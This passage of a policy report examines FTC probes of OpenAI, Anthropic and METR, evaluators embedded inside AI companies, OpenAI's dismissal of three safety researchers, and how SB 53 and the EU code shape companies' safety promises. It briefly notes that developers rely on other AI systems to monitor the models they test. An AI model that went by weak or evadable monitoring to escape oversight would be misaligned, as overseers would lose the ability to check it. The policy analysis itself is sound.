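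The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it typically gets an order that binds the company for many years, and it can seek large penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier order about its privacy practices. The inquiry could therefore have its greatest effect years later, if it leads to an order that requires a company to keep its safety promises and that the company can't change by itself.

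### Inspectors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A law can punish a company for breaking a promise only if someone finds out. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic also covers METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face incident. METR now has its own people inside both companies.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work and behave.

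| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access and scope | Similar to an employee's | Each works within an agreed scope |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto a report | They publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Other evaluators | Less access and more limited rights to publish | Not part of these agreements |

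Anthropic's arrangement looks stronger for checking promises, because an inspector with general access can follow up on something unexpected, such as a meeting where managers discussed skipping a test. An inspector with a fixed scope may never hear of it. OpenAI's arrangement brings in more kinds of expertise, and four groups are less likely than one to miss a problem. The difference in redaction may matter too, because almost everything an inspector sees inside an AI company is confidential. A company that could remove anything confidential could in principle remove the most important findings. Delaying the report until after the model is released can be just as harmful.

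Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. METR has similar access, but bank examiners work for regulators that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can only publish its criticism.

Publication can still be useful. In its November review, for example, METR wrote that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers would have had much less reason to suspect this from Anthropic's public report alone. According to Johnson, METR staff have also told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. Outsiders would struggle to discover this sort of practice.

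The FTC's interest in METR could make outside inspections harder. If an inspector's notes can become evidence, company lawyers may advise staff to say less in front of inspectors. But an inspector whose records no authority could ever see would do little to help enforce a promise. Legislators could ease this conflict by requiring inspections, so that a company couldn't respond to unwelcome attention by ending them. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators, while the EU code requires outside evaluation in most cases.

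### The dismissals at OpenAI

Inspectors also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

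The three dispute this. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a reasonable rule protecting legitimate company secrets while trying to help an evaluator. But even if OpenAI was right to fire them, other employees may now hesitate before telling an inspector something awkward. SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act, but it doesn't include outside evaluators among those recipients.

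The agreements with the four assessors followed about a month later. They could reduce this uncertainty by telling employees plainly what they may discuss with assessors. A rule requiring permission for every conversation would increase the uncertainty.

### Do legal duties lead companies to promise less?

If the law punishes companies for breaking promises but not for declining to make them, a cautious lawyer will advise a company to promise as little as possible. OpenAI's documents partly support this objection. The Midas Project's February complaint relied on the Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI published the separate governance document and named it as its framework under SB 53. On the page announcing the change, OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

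One of those is OpenAI's firmest promise to halt, its rule about stopping development at the Critical level. In the legal document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with unacceptable risks until further safeguards have sufficiently reduced them. But the document's only statement about continuing development is that a model with acceptable risks "may be approved" for it. The promise to stop development is therefore in the other document, which SB 53 less clearly makes binding. OpenAI would still take a risk by ignoring that promise, because the law also prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risks.

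The same documents contain evidence against the objection. OpenAI's legal framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control more generally, but its Preparedness Framework has no such categories. The EU code requires signatories to consider both, so in this case the law led OpenAI to promise more. The Midas Project's strongest complaint about Astra concerns one of these additions.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. This timing fits the objection, but it is weak evidence that the law caused the withdrawal. Anthropic gave other reasons, including ambiguous tests and careless competitors, and it handles its legal duties in separate documents.

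OpenAI has also asked for more regulation. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) urged California to avoid duplicating existing EU rules. A year later it wanted the state to strengthen SB 53, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for a national law with mandatory safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI risks little by supporting a law that may never pass, but it also has a commercial reason to want one, because a standard that binds every developer removes much of the disadvantage of being careful.

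The objection is therefore much stronger against SB 53 than against the European approach. California has made it risky for a company to break a promise, but the company can avoid that risk by not making the promise. In the EU, a company that weakens its framework can fall below the code's standard and face a regulator with the power to withdraw its model. The Commission has had that power only since August 2026, and companies don't yet know how strictly it will enforce the code.
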